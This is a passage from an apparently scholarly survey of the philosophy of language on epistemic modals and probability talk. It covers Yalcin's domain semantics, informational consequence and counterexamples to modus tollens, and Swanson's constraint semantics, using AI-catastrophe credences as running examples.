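Without "likely", a conditional is demanding. Ana's state does not accept the one in the last row because some of her early worlds contain no catastrophe. With "likely" added, the conditional places a condition on a conditional probability, the probability of B given A. Ernest Adams had argued that people's willingness to accept a conditional closely tracks this probability. In 1976 David Lewis proved that no general way of assigning propositions to conditionals makes their probabilities always match the conditional probabilities. Some philosophers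 concluded that a theory of meaning could not cover conditionals at all. Yalcin agrees that conditionals do not express sets of worlds, but he takes their meanings to be conditions on probability spaces, and these can still combine with the meanings of other words.

The clauses for "if" and "must" also predict that adding "must" to a conditional can leave its meaning unchanged. Someone who knows that either the butler or the gardener did it can say "If the butler did not do it, the gardener did" or "If the butler did not do it, the gardener must have." The two sound equivalent, and on Yalcin's theory they are, because the first part of each sentence removes the worlds where the butler did it, and the gardener did it in every world that remains.

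Word order is harder to explain. "It is probable that, if AI arrives early, there will be a catastrophe" and "If AI arrives early, catastrophe is likely" usually sound equivalent, as Yalcin accepts. But if "probably" applies to the whole conditional, the semantic clauses give the two sentences different meanings. Relative to any given information state, the inner conditional is true at every world or at none, so its probability is 1 or 0. For Ana it is 0, because in some of the worlds she leaves open, AI arrives early and there is no catastrophe. One solution is that "if" limits the worlds that "probably" covers, whatever the order of the two words. Many linguists favour an analysis of this kind for independent reasons.

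Conditionals with a modal in the if-clause raise a further problem. Evaluating "If catastrophe is likely, governments should act" requires finding the state nearest to Ben's in which catastrophe has a probability above one half. Ben could reach such a state by raising the probability of catastrophe in the early worlds, the later ones or both, and it is not obvious which change is smallest. Yalcin mentions one possible rule, choosing the state with the least relative entropy (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another), but warns that it has pitfalls.

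An epistemic contradiction after "if" is simpler, because no state with any open worlds accepts "it is raining and it might not be raining". The conditional makes no sense because there is no state to move to. This explanation requires the new state to accept the whole "if" clause. If we only removed the worlds where the clause is false, it would be raining in all the remaining worlds, and "If it is raining and it might not be raining, then it is raining" would wrongly come out as trivially true.

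### Whose information counts when nobody says "suppose"

Ana's sentence "Catastrophe is likely" has no verb like "suppose" or "believe" to supply an information state. The semantic clauses determine whether the sentence is true relative to each information state, but a further theory is needed to explain what Ana does by uttering it. MacFarlane calls a theory that derives the truth of an actual utterance from the clauses a postsemantics. Ninan uses the distinction between semantics and postsemantics to argue that the clauses are neutral between contextualism, relativism and expressivism.

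The semantic clauses are compatible with descriptivism if we add a contextualist postsemantics, on which the conversation determines whose evidence serves as the information state. So the clauses alone don't show that Ana states no fact. To reach that conclusion, Yalcin also needs the Pluto case and the difficulty of saying whose evidence would count.

A relativist says that the relevant information belongs to whoever is assessing the claim. The survey *Relativism* (2011) defines relativism as the view that some assertions or beliefs are accurate only relative to a context of assessment. On this view of "likely", the same utterance by Ana is true as she assesses it and false as Ben assesses it.

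MacFarlane (2008), in *Epistemic Modals Are Assessment-Sensitive*, defends this view with an example. Sally says, "Joe might be in Boston right now." Someone who saw Joe in Berkeley an hour ago overhears her. MacFarlane expects this listener to judge that Sally spoke falsely, but not if she had said, "For all I know, Joe's in Boston." Sally would also normally take back her actual remark on hearing the news, and it would be odd for her to stand by it.

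A contextualist could reply that Sally was speaking about what everyone within earshot knew. But MacFarlane points out that someone listening through a wiretap, or playing a recording of the conversation a year later, would judge the remark the same way. If the relevant group must include everyone who will ever consider the remark, Sally was in no position to make it. On a relativist view, she can base the remark on what she knows, and later listeners can judge it by what they know.

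The argument depends on firm judgments about such cases, and Yalcin doubts that people have them. In Yalcin's version, a gangster, Fat Tony, plants evidence of his own murder and then watches experts discuss it on television. One of them says, "Fat Tony might be dead." Yalcin finds that some people call this true, some call it false and others decline to choose. If so, relativism predicts a clearer verdict than people give, although a relativist could explain part of the variation if some people are judging from the expert's position.

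Expressivists read Ana as expressing a feature of her own state and putting it forward for Ben to share, so they don't look for a privileged information state. In *Expressivism by force*, Yalcin (2016) distinguishes two things that philosophers have called "force": the kind of act a speaker performs, such as predicting, ordering or promising, and the characteristic change that an utterance makes to the state of the conversation. Yalcin recommends that expressivists build on the second. They then avoid the weakness of Price's view, which explained a word's meaning by the act it performs, because the meaning comes from clauses that also apply inside longer sentences.

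MacFarlane objects that expressivists have given up on truth-conditional semantics for epistemic modals. The objection is fair against older versions of expressivism, but not against Yalcin's, which uses almost the same semantic clauses as MacFarlane's own theory.

Every sentence, with or without "likely", picks out a property of information states, the property of accepting it. A state accepts "There will be a catastrophe" when all its open worlds contain one. A state that doesn't yet accept that sentence can come to do so only by excluding the worlds without a catastrophe. But it can come to accept "Catastrophe is likely" without excluding any worlds, if enough probability shifts to the worlds with a catastrophe.

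On Yalcin's version, the clauses give a sentence its meaning, and a separate theory of conversation determines which property of states a speaker expresses. *Semantic expressivism for epistemic modals* calls this "pragmatic expressivism" and argues against it. It instead ties the meaning of a "might" sentence directly to the property of a believer's state that the sentence expresses. That would make it harder for a contextualist or relativist to adopt the same clauses, but it requires a different account of how "might" combines with other words.

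## Informational consequence and the failure of modus tollens

The clauses of domain semantics determine which information states accept a sentence, but not which sentences follow from which. So Yalcin also has to define consequence to block the two-line proof that "might p" entails p.

### Truth at a context and acceptance

Philosophers usually say that a conclusion follows from some premises when it is true in every context where the premises are true. Applying this definition to "might" requires each context to supply an information state, as contextualists think it does. Yalcin assumes that this state always leaves open the actual world and usually others too. In Ana's windowless room on a dry day, "It is not raining" and "It might be raining" are then both true, so epistemic contradictions are consistent by this definition.

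That does not affect Yalcin's explanation of the data about "suppose" and "if", which depends only on the clauses. But Yalcin gives two reasons for wanting a different definition. Truth at a context depends on whose information counts, and philosophers disagree about that. The definition also fails to count a simple inference as valid. People who suppose that it is not raining will conclude, on that supposition, that it is not the case that it might be raining. The logician Jan Łukasiewicz proposed this inference as a general principle in 1930.

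Informational consequence preserves acceptance instead of truth. A conclusion follows when every information state that accepts the premises accepts the conclusion. Three results follow:

- "It is not raining and it might be raining" is inconsistent, because no state with any open worlds accepts it.
- "It might be raining" does not entail "It is raining". A state with one wet world and one dry world accepts "It might be raining" but not "It is raining".
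- "It is not raining" entails "It is not the case that it might be raining". If all the open worlds are dry, none is wet.

The two-line proof fails because a state can leave p undecided, accepting neither p nor "not p". A state that accepts "might p" cannot accept "not p", but it need not accept p. "Likely" works the same way. Ana accepts "Catastrophe is likely", so she cannot accept "There will be no catastrophe", but this does not commit her to "There will be a catastrophe".

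### The marble under the cup

Modus tollens is the rule that "if A, B" and "not B" together entail "not A". Yalcin argues that it can fail when B contains "likely". An urn holds 100 marbles:

| | Blue | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Small | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Somebody draws a marble at random from 100 and hides it under a cup. Forty of the marbles are big, and 30 of those are red, so the probability that the marble is red given that it is big is 0.75. Only 40 of the 100 are red, so the probability that it is red is 0.40. An onlooker who knows these numbers can therefore say "If the marble is big, it is likely red" and also "The marble is not likely red". Modus tollens would then imply that the marble is not big. But the onlooker has learned nothing about its size, and 40 of the 100 marbles are big.

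Yalcin's theory explains why the conclusion does not follow. A state accepts the conditional if red has a probability above one half once we remove the worlds with a small marble. It accepts "The marble is not likely red" if red has a probability of one half or less before we remove anything. A state can meet both conditions and leave open that the marble is big. The premises do entail the weaker claim that the marble might not be big. If it were big in every open world, there would be nothing to remove, and red would have to be both likely and not likely.

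Arguments about AI can go wrong in the same way. Suppose Carol's credence that AI will arrive early is 0.30, and her credence in catastrophe is 0.60 if it does and 0.10 if it does not. Her overall credence in catastrophe is then 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.25. She accepts both "If AI arrives early, catastrophe is likely" and "Catastrophe is not likely". It would be a mistake to infer from these that she expects AI to arrive late or ought to rule out early arrival.

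Carol could have accepted both sentences even if she had thought early arrival likely. Suppose a fourth speaker, Dan, has credences that match the numbers in Yalcin's three-world model: 0.40 in early arrival with a catastrophe, 0.30 in early arrival without one and 0.30 in later arrival without one. His credence in early arrival is 0.70, and his credence in catastrophe given early arrival is 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.57. But his overall credence in catastrophe is 0.40, so he accepts the same two sentences as Carol.

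Modus tollens fails even if consequence is defined as preserving truth rather than acceptance. Suppose the relevant information state is the onlooker's and the marble is in fact big. On Yalcin's clause for "if", both premises are then true and the conclusion is false.

Yalcin credits Lewis Carroll with an earlier example of this kind. Three barbers, Allen, Brown and Carr, share a shop. At least one of them is always in, and Allen never leaves without Brown. If Carr is out, then if Allen is out, Brown is in, because somebody must be. But it is not the case that if Allen is out, Brown is in, because Brown is out whenever Allen is. Modus tollens would let us conclude that Carr is in, yet Carr may be out if Allen is in.

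Modus tollens works again when "believes" comes before "likely" or "probably". If the marble's being big would guarantee that John believes it is probably red, and he does not believe this, then the marble is not big. After "believes", "probably red" is evaluated against John's own information, so it describes a fact about him. "Knows" is more complicated, because nobody can know something that is not so. If the marble is not big, then it is not probably big, so John does not know that it is probably big. But if John does know that it is probably big, it does not follow that it is big. Yalcin concludes that some claims about knowledge do not purely state facts. If Carol says "Ana knows that catastrophe is likely", she is partly expressing her own view that catastrophe is likely.

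### Can the rule be saved?

One defence of modus tollens is that it has so many good instances that the counterexample must be faulty. Yalcin agrees that those instances are good. For example, "If the marble is big, it is red" and "The marble is not red" entail that the marble is not big, and Yalcin's theory counts that argument as valid. A theory should separate the good arguments from the bad ones, and several existing theories do.

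Another defence of modus tollens is that "likely" changes its meaning between the premises, because the conditional concerns the probability of red among the big marbles and the other premise concerns all the marbles. Yalcin agrees that the premises differ in this way but denies that the word changes its meaning. On his view, "likely" always depends on an information state, and "if" changes that state. He sees no reason to suppose that the context changes without independent evidence that it does.

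A third defence concerns scope, the part of a sentence to which a word applies. Perhaps "If the marble is big, it is likely red" really means "It is likely that, if the marble is big, it is red". Then "The marble is not likely red" would not deny the second half of the conditional, and the argument would not be an instance of modus tollens. Yalcin replies that the defender has to show that "likely" must apply to the whole conditional, since the counterexample works as long as it can apply to the second half alone. The proposal would also rule out ordinary reasoning from "If the marble is big, it is likely red" and "The marble is big" to "The marble is likely red". It also fails for sentences such as "If Sally comes, Isaac will come and Steve will probably come." Given that Sally comes, it follows that Isaac will come, but this would not follow if "probably" applied to the whole sentence.

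The restrictor analysis, which David Lewis began and Angelika Kratzer developed, poses a more basic challenge. It treats an "if" clause as limiting the possibilities that a modal covers, much as "marble" limits what "every" covers in "every marble". "If the marble is big, it is likely red" therefore means that red is likely among the possibilities where the marble is big. On this view, the conditional does not join two complete sentences, so it contains no sentence "it is likely red" for the other premise to deny.

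This removes the counterexample, but Yalcin argues that it does not save modus tollens. The rule needs a general notion of the consequent, the part of a conditional that "then" introduces. If the consequent were just "the marble is red", then "If the marble is big, it is likely red" and "The marble is not red" would entail that the marble is not big, which is absurd. So either the rule has exceptions or it rests on a mistake about the structure of conditionals. The same worry applies to modus ponens, the rule that "if A, B" and "A" entail "B".

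### Modals as pronouns

Stojnić (2016), in *One's Modus Ponens*, supplies the independent evidence that Yalcin thought was missing. Suppose someone says, "If Jane is out, then she is having fun," then points at Mary and says, "She is not having fun." It doesn't follow that Jane is in, but this is not a failure of modus tollens, because "she" refers to Jane in the first sentence and Mary in the second. Stojnić argues that the interpretation of "likely" shifts in the same way between the premises about the marble.

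Modals resemble pronouns in several ways. In "A wolf might walk in. It would eat you first", "would" picks up the possibility that the previous sentence introduced, as "it" picks up the wolf. The possibility can also come from the surroundings. Someone looking at an expensive stereo in a shop can say, "My neighbors would kill me," and mean "if I bought this."

Stojnić also needs a rule for when the shift occurs. Otherwise a defender of modus tollens could explain away any counterexample by saying that some word had changed its meaning. The rule comes from work on how sentences in a conversation relate to each other. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if the poke was a result of the tickling, and Stanley if the speaker is listing what happened to Stanley. Similarly, the second half of a conditional elaborates on the possibility that its "if" clause introduced, so "likely"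 covers only the big marbles. "The marble is not likely red" does not elaborate on that possibility, so its "likely" covers all the marbles. Once the sentences' logical form includes this shift, the argument is no longer an instance of modus tollens, and Stojnić proves that the resulting logic is classical.

Stojnić also argues that if we reject modus tollens, we must reject another rule too. Suppose that the marble is big. Then it is likely red. But it is not likely red. So it is not big. This argument is as bad as Yalcin's, and it uses only modus ponens and reductio, the rule that lets us reject a supposition once it leads to a contradiction. Yalcin keeps modus ponens and gives up reductio for sentences with modals.

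Yalcin and Stojnić agree about which possibilities each "likely" covers and which arguments are good, but disagree about whether the shift changes what "likely" contributes to the sentence. On Stojnić's account, a sentence with "likely" still has ordinary truth-conditions, so a descriptivist can accept everything said about the urn. The example is good evidence that "likely" depends on information that "if" can change, but much weaker evidence that Ana states no fact when she calls catastrophe likely. Salerno (2013), in *How to Embed Epistemic Modals without Violating Modus Tollens*, also defends the rule, but objects that explanations based on a change of meaning predict such changes where there are none.

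### Reasoning from uncertain premises

Most reasoning about AI starts from premises that people find probable but do not accept. Schulz's objection to Yalcin in *Epistemic modals and informational consequence* (2010) concerns such reasoning.

Santorio (2018), in *Credence for Epistemic Discourse*, explains the objection with Schulz's example. A person can be very confident of "They are at home" and have little or no confidence in "They must be at home". But every state that accepts the first sentence accepts the second, so the inference is valid under informational consequence. Schulz holds that a rational person who sees that a conclusion follows from a single premise should be at least as confident of the conclusion as of the premise. By that standard, the inference is invalid.

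Ben's credence that there will be no catastrophe is 0.92. "There will be no catastrophe" informationally entails "It is not the case that there might be a catastrophe". But Ben leaves a catastrophe open, so he has no confidence in this conclusion. Yalcin's clauses agree with this, since they make the conclusion false at all of Ben's open worlds. The inference therefore leads from a premise with a probability of 0.92 to a conclusion with a probability of 0.

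A defender of informational consequence can reply that sentences with "might" and "must" have no probabilities. This reply suits expressivists. If such a sentence expresses a feature of a credal state, then there is no further proposition for a credence to be about. Santorio reports that some people do find it awkward to give probabilities to "might" sentences, but shows that the problem also arises with conditionals, where the awkwardness largely disappears. Somebody has rolled a fair die, and you have not seen the result:

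| Sentence | Confidence |
|---|---|
| If the die landed even, then it landed on six if it was not two or four | Certain |
| The die landed even | 1/2 |
| If the die did not land on two or four, it landed on six | 1/4 |

The last sentence follows from the other two by modus ponens, which informational consequence validates. When Santorio asked people informally, most gave the last sentence low confidence, and several said 1/4. Yet a person who accepts the first two sentences cannot sensibly add that we still don't know whether, if the die did not land on two or four, it landed on six. The inference seems good for someone who accepts the premises but not for someone who is unsure of them.

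This suggests keeping both notions, using truth-preserving consequence to reason under uncertainty and informational consequence to reason from what one already accepts. In *The Orthologic of Epistemic Modals*, Holliday and Mandelkern (2022) see no conflict between studying the two. They study truth preservation, and argue that everyone needs an account of it because a logic of acceptance does not settle which inferences preserve probability.

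But Santorio finds a serious difficulty even for this division of labour. It requires only the assumption that informational consequence preserves certainty. If Ben became certain that there would be no catastrophe, he would also be certain that it was not the case that there might be one. So conditional on no catastrophe, the probability that it is not the case that there might be one is 1. By the usual definition of conditional probability, the probability of both is 1 × 0.92 = 0.92. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, so Ben should already have a credence of at least 0.92 that it is not the case that there might be a catastrophe, although he thinks there might be. The same steps apply to any informational inference.

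Santorio sees two ways out, both radical. One is to deny that sentences with "might", "must" and "if" have probabilities at all, even though people readily assign them probabilities in the die example. The other is to change the theory of probability. *Probability for epistemic modalities* (Goldstein and Santorio 2021) does this, with theories of meaning and probability that both depend on information. An expressivist who wants to keep informational consequence has to choose one of these, so Yalcin's original explanation, though simple, has a drawback.

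### From "probably p" to "probably q"

Chancy modus ponens is the rule that "probably p" and "if p, q" entail "probably q". It often works. For example, from "it is probably raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet", we can conclude that the street is probably wet. Neth (2019) gives a counterexample in *Chancy Modus Ponens* with three horses in a race. Horses A and C are on the red team, and horse B is on the blue team. A has a 55% chance of winning, B has 30% and C has 15%.

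Three horses are in a race. A and C are red and have a 55% and a 15% chance of winning, while B is not red and has a 30% chance. A red horse will probably win, since the chance is 70%. If a red horse wins, then it will be C if it is not A. But it is not probable that C will win if A does not, because C would win only one in three of the races that A loses.

Neth modelled the race on an example that Vann McGee offered in 1985 against modus ponens. Before the 1980 US presidential election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But they had no reason to believe that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. Neth replies that they had reason to think only that a Republican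 win was highly probable. If a perfectly reliable oracle had told them that a Republican would win, they could have drawn the conclusion. The example therefore refutes chancy modus ponens but not ordinary modus ponens, as Yalcin's theory predicts.

Lissia's *From McGee's puzzle to the Lottery Paradox* shows that this kind of trouble can arise without a special theory of "if". Suppose Pasquale will order pizza (probability 0.4), pasta (0.4) or roast beef (0.2), and that we should believe whatever has a probability of at least 0.6. Then we should believe that he will order pizza or pasta (0.8) and that he won't order pizza (0.6). These entail that he will order pasta, which has a probability of only 0.4. If belief is just high credence, even basic rules of inference can lead from beliefs we should have to one we should not. This is a reason to distinguish acceptance, which requires a state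 to exclude the alternatives, from high credence.

Neth also proves that chancy modus ponens is safe on Yalcin's theory whenever the truth of q does not depend on the information state. The premise "probably p" puts more than half the probability on worlds where p is true, and "if p, q" ensures that q is true at all of those worlds, so more than half the probability falls on worlds where q is true. This proof fails if q contains "likely" or another conditional, because q may then be true relative to the information we have after adding p but false relative to the information we have now.

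For example, Dan accepts "AI will probably arrive early" (0.70) and "If AI arrives early, catastrophe is likely" (0.57), but he does not accept that catastrophe is likely, because his credence in catastrophe is 0.40. The inference would be safe if the conditional were "If AI arrives early, there will be a catastrophe", since Dan would then have to give catastrophe at least 0.70. Sarah Moss, another expressivist about probability talk, accepts the rule without Neth's restriction, provided that every modal in the argument depends on the same context. Neth notes that Moss could attribute the counterexamples to a shift of context, much as Stojnić does with the urn.

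### Other casualties

Santorio points out that informational consequence invalidates several other classical forms of reasoning when modals are present, including reductio and proof by cases. Each of these infers one entailment from another.

Contraposition, the principle that if p entails q, then "not q" entails "not p", fails for informational consequence. "It is raining" informationally entails "It must be raining", but "It is not the case that it must be raining" doesn't entail "It is not raining". Reductio also fails, because it would allow that last inference. Assuming "It is raining" yields "It must be raining", which contradicts the premise, so reductio would conclude "It is not raining".

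Proof by cases is the rule that if a conclusion follows from each of two alternatives, it follows from the claim that one of them holds. On Yalcin's theory, this rule can fail when the conclusion is about probability. Suppose there will either be an AI catastrophe or not. "There will be a catastrophe" informationally entails that the probability of catastrophe is 1, and "There will be no catastrophe" informationally entails that it is 0. Proof by cases would then imply that the probability is either 1 or 0, so every forecast in between is wrong. People sometimes say that a thing will either happen or not, so there is no point in putting a number on it. On Yalcin's theory, the mistake is to reason from what someone would accept after learning the answer to what they should accept before learning it.

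Holliday and Mandelkern think that Yalcin has changed the logic in the wrong place. "Either Sue won and might not have, or she lost and might have won" sounds as bad as an outright contradiction. But on Yalcin's theory, a state that leaves open both that Sue won and that she lost accepts this sentence, even though each half is inconsistent on its own. The first half is true at the worlds where she won, because the state also leaves open that she lost, and the second half is true at the worlds where she lost for the corresponding reason.

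In their logic, "Sue won and might not have" is a contradiction wherever it occurs, but two sentences can contradict each other without one entailing the negation of the other. That blocks the step from "might p" to p. They also give up distributivity, the law that "A, and either B or C" is equivalent to "either A and B, or A and C". It is fine to say that Sue might or might not have won and that she either won or lost. Distributivity would turn this admission of ignorance into a contradiction. They keep the laws for which they see no counterexamples, such as the law that either p or "not p" is true.

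*Epistemic Modals in Hypothetical Reasoning* (2023) adds the classical rules for "some" to the list of failures. Holliday and Mandelkern observe that the counterexamples always combine sentences with different numbers of nested epistemic modals, such as "Sue won" (none) and "Sue might not have won" (one). In their system, reasoning is fully classical as long as all the sentences have the same number of nested modals.

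## Constraint semantics: sentences as sets of permitted credal states

Swanson's constraint semantics assigns each sentence a set of credal states directly, without using truth at a world as Yalcin's clauses do. Swanson set out to explain how people share their uncertainty by talking, whereas Yalcin started from the question of why people cannot suppose certain things.

### Two hypotheses that do not fit together

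Swanson's 2010 conference handout, *Constraint Semantics and the Language of Subjective Uncertainty*, sets out two claims that many philosophers have found plausible. The doxastic hypothesis, which concerns belief, is that no list of propositions fully describes a typical person's state of mind. A list of every proposition in which she has high credence would still omit her belief that it might rain today. The assertion hypothesis is that propositions are enough to describe what people assert. On that view, a person who says that it might rain conveys a proposition about the information that she or her community has.

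If the credal hypothesis and the assertion hypothesis are both true, people cannot assert some of what they believe. Ana's credence of 0.60 in catastrophe is not an outright belief in any proposition about AI, so her words would have to convey something else, such as a fact about evidence. Swanson keeps the credal hypothesis and rejects the assertion hypothesis, so that sentences convey the same kind of thing that Bayesians use to model minds. A descriptivist can instead remove the tension by holding that a credence is itself a belief in some proposition, perhaps one about evidential probability.

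### How the meanings combine

A constraint is a set of credal states. Roughly, a sentence's constraint contains the states that someone could be in while accepting the sentence. The constraint for "There is a 4% chance that Bob won the raffle" contains every state with a credence of 0.04 in Bob's having won. Alice believes that there is a 4% chance if her state is in that set, so she, like Fido, needs no beliefs about her own beliefs.

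The handout models credal states with ordinary probabilities, and in that model "Al is tall" requires a credence of 1. A later version uses enriched measures, which give each proposition a pair: a credence, and a mark that is 1 for belief and 0 for disbelief. The mark separates outright belief from high credence, which seem to differ when someone is 99.9% confident that a lottery ticket will lose but will not say flatly that it will. Theorists who think belief is just high enough credence can drop the mark and make small adjustments elsewhere.

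The values of some simple sentences are then as follows:

- "Al is tall" requires the mark 1 for the proposition that Al is tall.
- "There is a 50% chance that Al is tall" requires a credence of 0.5 in that proposition, whatever the mark.
- "It is not the case that there is a 50% chance that Al is tall" requires a credence other than 0.5.
- "There is a 50% chance that Al is tall, and Betty is nice" requires a credence of 0.5 in Al's being tall and the mark 1 for Betty's being nice.

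A sentence with "not" permits exactly the credal states that the original sentence rules out. Swanson first considered a different rule, on which "not" changes a required credence of x to 1 − x. That works for "Al is tall", which requires a credence of 1, so its negation requires 0. But a required credence of 0.5 would stay at 0.5, so "There is a 50% chance" and "It is not the case that there is a 50% chance" would mean the same. The rule would also turn the denial of a 75% chance into the assertion of a 25% chance.

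In conversation, "There isn't a 50% chance that Al is tall" often means that the chance is below 50%. The rule for "not" gives this reading if "a 50% chance" can mean "at least a 50% chance", because the negated sentence then permits only states with a credence below 0.5.

The mark also matters for "not". With credences alone, the states outside the constraint for "Al is tall" would include one with a credence of 0.99 that he is, so someone nearly sure that Al is tall could accept "Al is not tall". With marks, the states outside the constraint are states of disbelief that Al is tall. The drawback is that every state must then be one of belief or disbelief that Al is tall, which leaves no obvious place for a person with no opinion.

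A sentence joined by "and" permits only the credal states that both of its parts permit. This can leave a lot open, since a 50% chance that Al is tall and a 50% chance that Betty is tall are together compatible with any credence from 0 to 0.5 that both are. But the overlap can also be informative, as in an example of Allan Gibbard's that Swanson retells. Pete is playing poker against Mr Stone and has to call or fold. Zack has seen Stone's hand and signalled it to Pete, while Jack has seen both hands and knows that Pete's is weaker. Later Zack sends a note that reads "If Pete called, he won," and Jack sends one that reads "If Pete called, he lost." The recipient trusts both men and concludes that Pete folded.

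Neither man has made a mistake, but on many theories that give conditionals truth-conditions, their notes contradict each other unless each is about its writer's own information. Swanson describes a possible entry for "if" on which "If A, B" requires A to be as probable as the conjunction of A and B. Zack's note then requires all the probability of Pete's calling to be on worlds where he called and won, and Jack's requires all of it to be on worlds where he called and lost. Both can hold only if that probability is zero, so the credal states that both notes permit are just those that rule out Pete's having called, as the reader of the notes had concluded.

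### Why "or" is harder

Swanson gives an example that causes trouble for treating "or" as the union of two constraints (all the states that belong to at least one), the natural counterpart to treating "and" as their overlap. A speaker who is bad with names says that the firm is about as likely as not to hire John, or else about as likely as not to hire James. Suppose she is evenly split over which name is right. Her credence that the firm will hire John is about 0.25, and the same goes for James. She believes the whole sentence, but her state is in neither constraint, so it is not in the union. The same happens with "probably". If she thought that the person, whoever he was, had an 80% chance, she would believe "We will probably hire John or we will probably hire James" with a credence of only 0.40 in each.

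The union rule fails even without hedges, since people can believe that Al or Betty is tall without believing it of either one. Another rule in the handout handles that case by requiring certainty that at least one of the two things is true. But no relevant proposition is certain in every state that gives John an even chance, so under this rule the hiring sentence would exclude no states.

The later version uses disjunctive mixtures, which are states that blend a state from one constraint with a state from the other. The simplest blend is a weighted average. Carol, whose credence in catastrophe is 0.60 if AI arrives early and 0.10 if it does not, could say, "Either there is a 60% chance of catastrophe or there is a 10% chance." Her overall credence of 0.25 matches neither figure, but it is a mixture of the two, with weights of 0.30 for early arrival and 0.70 for later arrival.

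Simple averaging, however, counts too many people as believing Carol's sentence. Any credence between 0.10 and 0.60 is some average of those two numbers, so someone with a credence of 0.25 who thought the arrival date made no difference would also qualify. An idea in the handout suggests also requiring that the constraint's members be possible end states for the person, meaning that ruling out all but one would leave her in the one that remained. Carol meets this condition because learning when AI will arrive would move her to 0.60 or 0.10, but the other person does not, because she would stay at 0.25.

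Swanson doesn't say exactly which mixtures count, and treats the word "mixture" as a heuristic, since sets of probability functions might work better. Swanson thinks finding the right function is a task for formal epistemology, just as working out what justice is falls to ethicists and political philosophers rather than to people who study the meaning of "justice". This is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves the theory with only the general form of a meaning for "or".

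### The Judy Benjamin problem

Similarly, a hearer who accepts a sentence has to move to a single credal state, but the constraint usually contains many. Van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem shows how hard it is to say which one the hearer should adopt.

Van Fraassen's *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981) describes Judy, a soldier in the Blue Army who is lost with her patrol during a war game. Half the area is Blue territory and half is Red, and each half is divided into a Headquarters area and a Second Company area. Judy gives each of the four areas a probability of 0.25. Her headquarters radios that it doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red Headquarters area. The radio then fails. What should her credence be that she is in Blue territory?

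In van Fraassen's informal surveys of his audiences, people overwhelmingly said that it should stay at 0.5. The best-known formal rule gives a different answer. Under this rule, she adopts, out of all the states that fit the message, the one with the least relative entropy to her present state. *Updating Probabilities (2014)* describes the rule as a generalisation of Jeffrey's rule, which in turn extends ordinary conditioning to evidence that changes probabilities without making anything certain.

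| Area | Before the message | Intuitive answer | Least relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Headquarters | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.351 |
| Red Second Company | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| Blue (both areas) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.533 |

The probability of Blue rises, and van Fraassen jokes that Judy seems to be engaged in wishful thinking. It rises because the message forces a change only within Red territory. The rule weights that change by the probability of being in Red territory, so Judy can reduce the total change by becoming a little less confident that she is there.

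The effect can be large. Suppose Ben gives early AI a probability of 0.20, and gives catastrophe a probability of 0.20 if AI arrives early. He then accepts "If AI arrives early, there is an 80% chance of catastrophe." If he follows the rule, his credence in early arrival falls to about 0.10 and his overall credence in catastrophe rises from 0.08 to about 0.12. If he instead leaves his credence in early arrival alone, his overall credence in catastrophe rises to 0.20. It would be odd for Ben to think early AI half as likely as before just because he has heard that it would be dangerous.

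But Peter Williams pointed out to van Fraassen that the intuitive answer also has a problem. If headquarters had put the probability at 1 instead of 3/4, the message would have meant "You are not in the Red Second Company area." Ordinary conditioning on that proposition raises the probability of Blue from 1/2 to 2/3. So someone who keeps Blue at 1/2 for every lower figure from headquarters has to explain why it jumps to 2/3 when the figure is 1.

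Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, defend the intuitive answer that the probability of Blue stays at 1/2. They observe that the relative entropy rule raises this probability for any uneven odds headquarters gives. If Judy knew in advance that she would hear uneven odds, she would seem to have reason to become more confident in Blue before hearing anything. They propose that she instead treat the message as a fact about what headquarters believes, and condition on that fact in a larger space that includes headquarters' possible beliefs. Blue then stays at 1/2 under some natural assumptions, though they admit that the answer depends on those assumptions, including what else headquarters might have said. Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, argue that a particular use of Jeffrey's rule solves the problem, while McCutcheon criticizes both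 main answers.

Grove and Halpern in effect give the radio message a descriptivist reading. Van Fraassen takes the message as an instruction to Judy to make her credences fit it. Grove and Halpern object that headquarters sounds as though it is giving her true information, although the figure of 3/4 is not yet true of her own beliefs. An expressivist can reply that headquarters is expressing its own credences and offering them to her. But a sensible listener will still ask how headquarters came to have those credences, and constraint semantics does not model that reasoning.

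### Paint on the floor

Swanson's main argument against treating hedges as a softer kind of assertion uses sentences where a quantifier, such as "every" or "almost every", applies to a clause containing a modal. One example is "Almost every square inch of the floor might have paint on it." Suppose someone knows that exactly one small drop of paint fell on a large floor, and he has checked a few square inches and found them clean. He can properly say the sentence, because any of the remaining square inches might be the one with the paint.

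If "might" only weakened the force of an assertion, the speaker would be tentatively proposing that almost every square inch has paint on it. But he is certain that this is false, so it would be inappropriate to propose it, however tentatively. The hedge has to apply to each square inch separately, but the speaker makes no separate assertion about each one for it to weaken. The Russian sentence that Swanson translates as "Every time you take cocaine could be your last" is a similar example, since it is impossible for every time to be the last.

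In constraint semantics, a predicate such as "might have paint on it" takes a thing and gives a constraint. The constraint for "Almost every square inch might have paint on it" contains the states in which every square inch in some collection of almost all of them has at least as much credence of having paint on it as "might" requires. The theory builds this constraint as a disjunction of long conjunctions, one for each such collection. "At least two of these three companies will probably merge" works the same way, with one conjunction for each pair. The unresolved question about mixtures therefore also arises for quantifiers, since a speaker could believe that sentence without being able to say which pair.

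Linguists have questioned whether quantifiers can take scope over epistemic modals at all. Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou noticed that they often seem unable to. "Everyone might win the raffle", for example, tends to sound as if all the entrants could win together, whereas "Anyone might win the raffle" does not. Arregui agrees with Swanson that quantifiers can take wide scope, and *Anyone might but everyone won't* explains the contrary examples as illusions about scope caused by how speakers pick out the people they are talking about. The examples about paint and cocaine are hard to explain without wide scope, so the burden of proof seems to lie with those who deny that it is possible.

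### Assertion as advice

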